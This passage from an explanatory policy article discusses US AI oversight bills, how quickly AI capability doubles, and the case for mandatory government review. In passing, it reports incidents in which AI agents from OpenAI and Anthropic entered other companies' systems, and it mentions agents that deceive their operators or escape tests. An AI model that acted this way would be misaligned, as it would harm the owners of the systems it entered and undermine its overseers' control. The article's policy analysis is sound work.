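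California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. California's law was already in force when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, entered other companies' systems. The law relies mainly on disclosure and does not require approval of each test, so a company can publish a good plan and still make a mistake in carrying it out. These incidents therefore don't show that the law failed.

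### The wait compared with the pace of AI

One way to compare these intervals with the speed of AI progress is to count how many times AI's abilities double during them. METR, an American research group, measures the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute used a stricter version, which requires success in 80% of attempts, and estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that this length doubles every 4.2 months.

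If the task length doubles every four months (about 122 days), it grows by a factor of 2^(t/122) over a wait of t days.

| Interval | Days | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA review without an extension | 30 | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| Armagh to the railway law | 79 | 0.65 | 1.6 times |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to 4 December 2026 | 141 | 1.2 | 2.2 times |
| Orient No. 2 to the mine law | 208 | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
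| Signing of the EU's AI Act to its enforcement | 780 | 6.4 | About 85 times |
| A ten-year wait | 3,652 | 30 | About a billion times |

The last row is not a forecast, because nobody can know that the trend will last for 30 doublings. If it did, a model that now manages a one-hour task would manage one that takes a person more than 100,000 years of continuous work. The trend is already hard to measure. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours.

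The table also measures capability, not harm. A model that can complete a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, because the danger depends on what the model can reach, what safeguards surround it and what people ask it to do. Anthropic's July incident happened because somebody had left a test environment connected to the internet, and a less capable model might have done no damage there. Capability could also double several times without anyone being hurt, and the next small improvement could then make a serious attack feasible.

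The doublings are more useful as a guide to how quickly a law or test goes out of date. The Kill Switch Act would have officials revise its definitions of covered companies and models every year, or once every three doublings. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing and spending thresholds but, according to Trahan's summary, not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, some of those models could fall outside the act.

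### Should review be mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory review say a voluntary system depends on the companies it is meant to check. An AI company that is behind its competitors may be as reluctant to wait 30 days as the worst-equipped British railways were to follow their inspectors' advice. Gottheimer also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His argument is most persuasive for weapons, where a tester may need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. But an aide to Cantwell's committee told Roll Call that third-party testers might have the right expertise on agents that deceive their operators or escape from tests.

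The evidence may also become harder to get. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that oversight gets more difficult as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. If so, a review body that waits ten years for access will start with a harder job than one that gets access now.

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, says the objection he hears is competition with China. A 30-day review would set an American company's newest model back by about a quarter of a doubling, which could matter in a close race. But the company could continue its research during the review, and the American AI Security Act caps the delay at 60 days. The delay would be much greater if reviewers could extend the deadline repeatedly or if every small update needed a new review. The bill requires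 a new review only after a substantial modification, so how often companies need one depends largely on how the Commerce Department defines that term.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, objects to fixed rules because he says AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He prefers competing private verifiers whom the government licenses and can remove. Fathom developed and promotes this model, so it has an interest in the outcome. If verifiers compete, companies may also choose the most lenient one. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this risk by having a federal auditor report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry.

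The events of June 2026 support both sides. They show that officials will stop a model if they are worried enough, even without a law designed for the purpose. A proper statute would at least require them to give reasons and face a hearing. But the events also show that politics can influence the decision. If advisers close to the President can outweigh the government's own testers, officials could use a stronger power to help a favoured company or punish a disfavoured one. The FRONTIER Act's written findings, expiry dates and court review would make that harder but not impossible.

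Any of these systems would also need staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the work the bill would give a new under secretary, including licensing verifiers, reviewing confidential incident reports and advising on emergency orders. The bill sets a 180-day deadline, about one and a half doublings, for three sets of rules. CAISI has some of the government's best technical staff, but its entire 2026 budget is less than the $20 million that one company could owe for a single day of defying a shutdown order.
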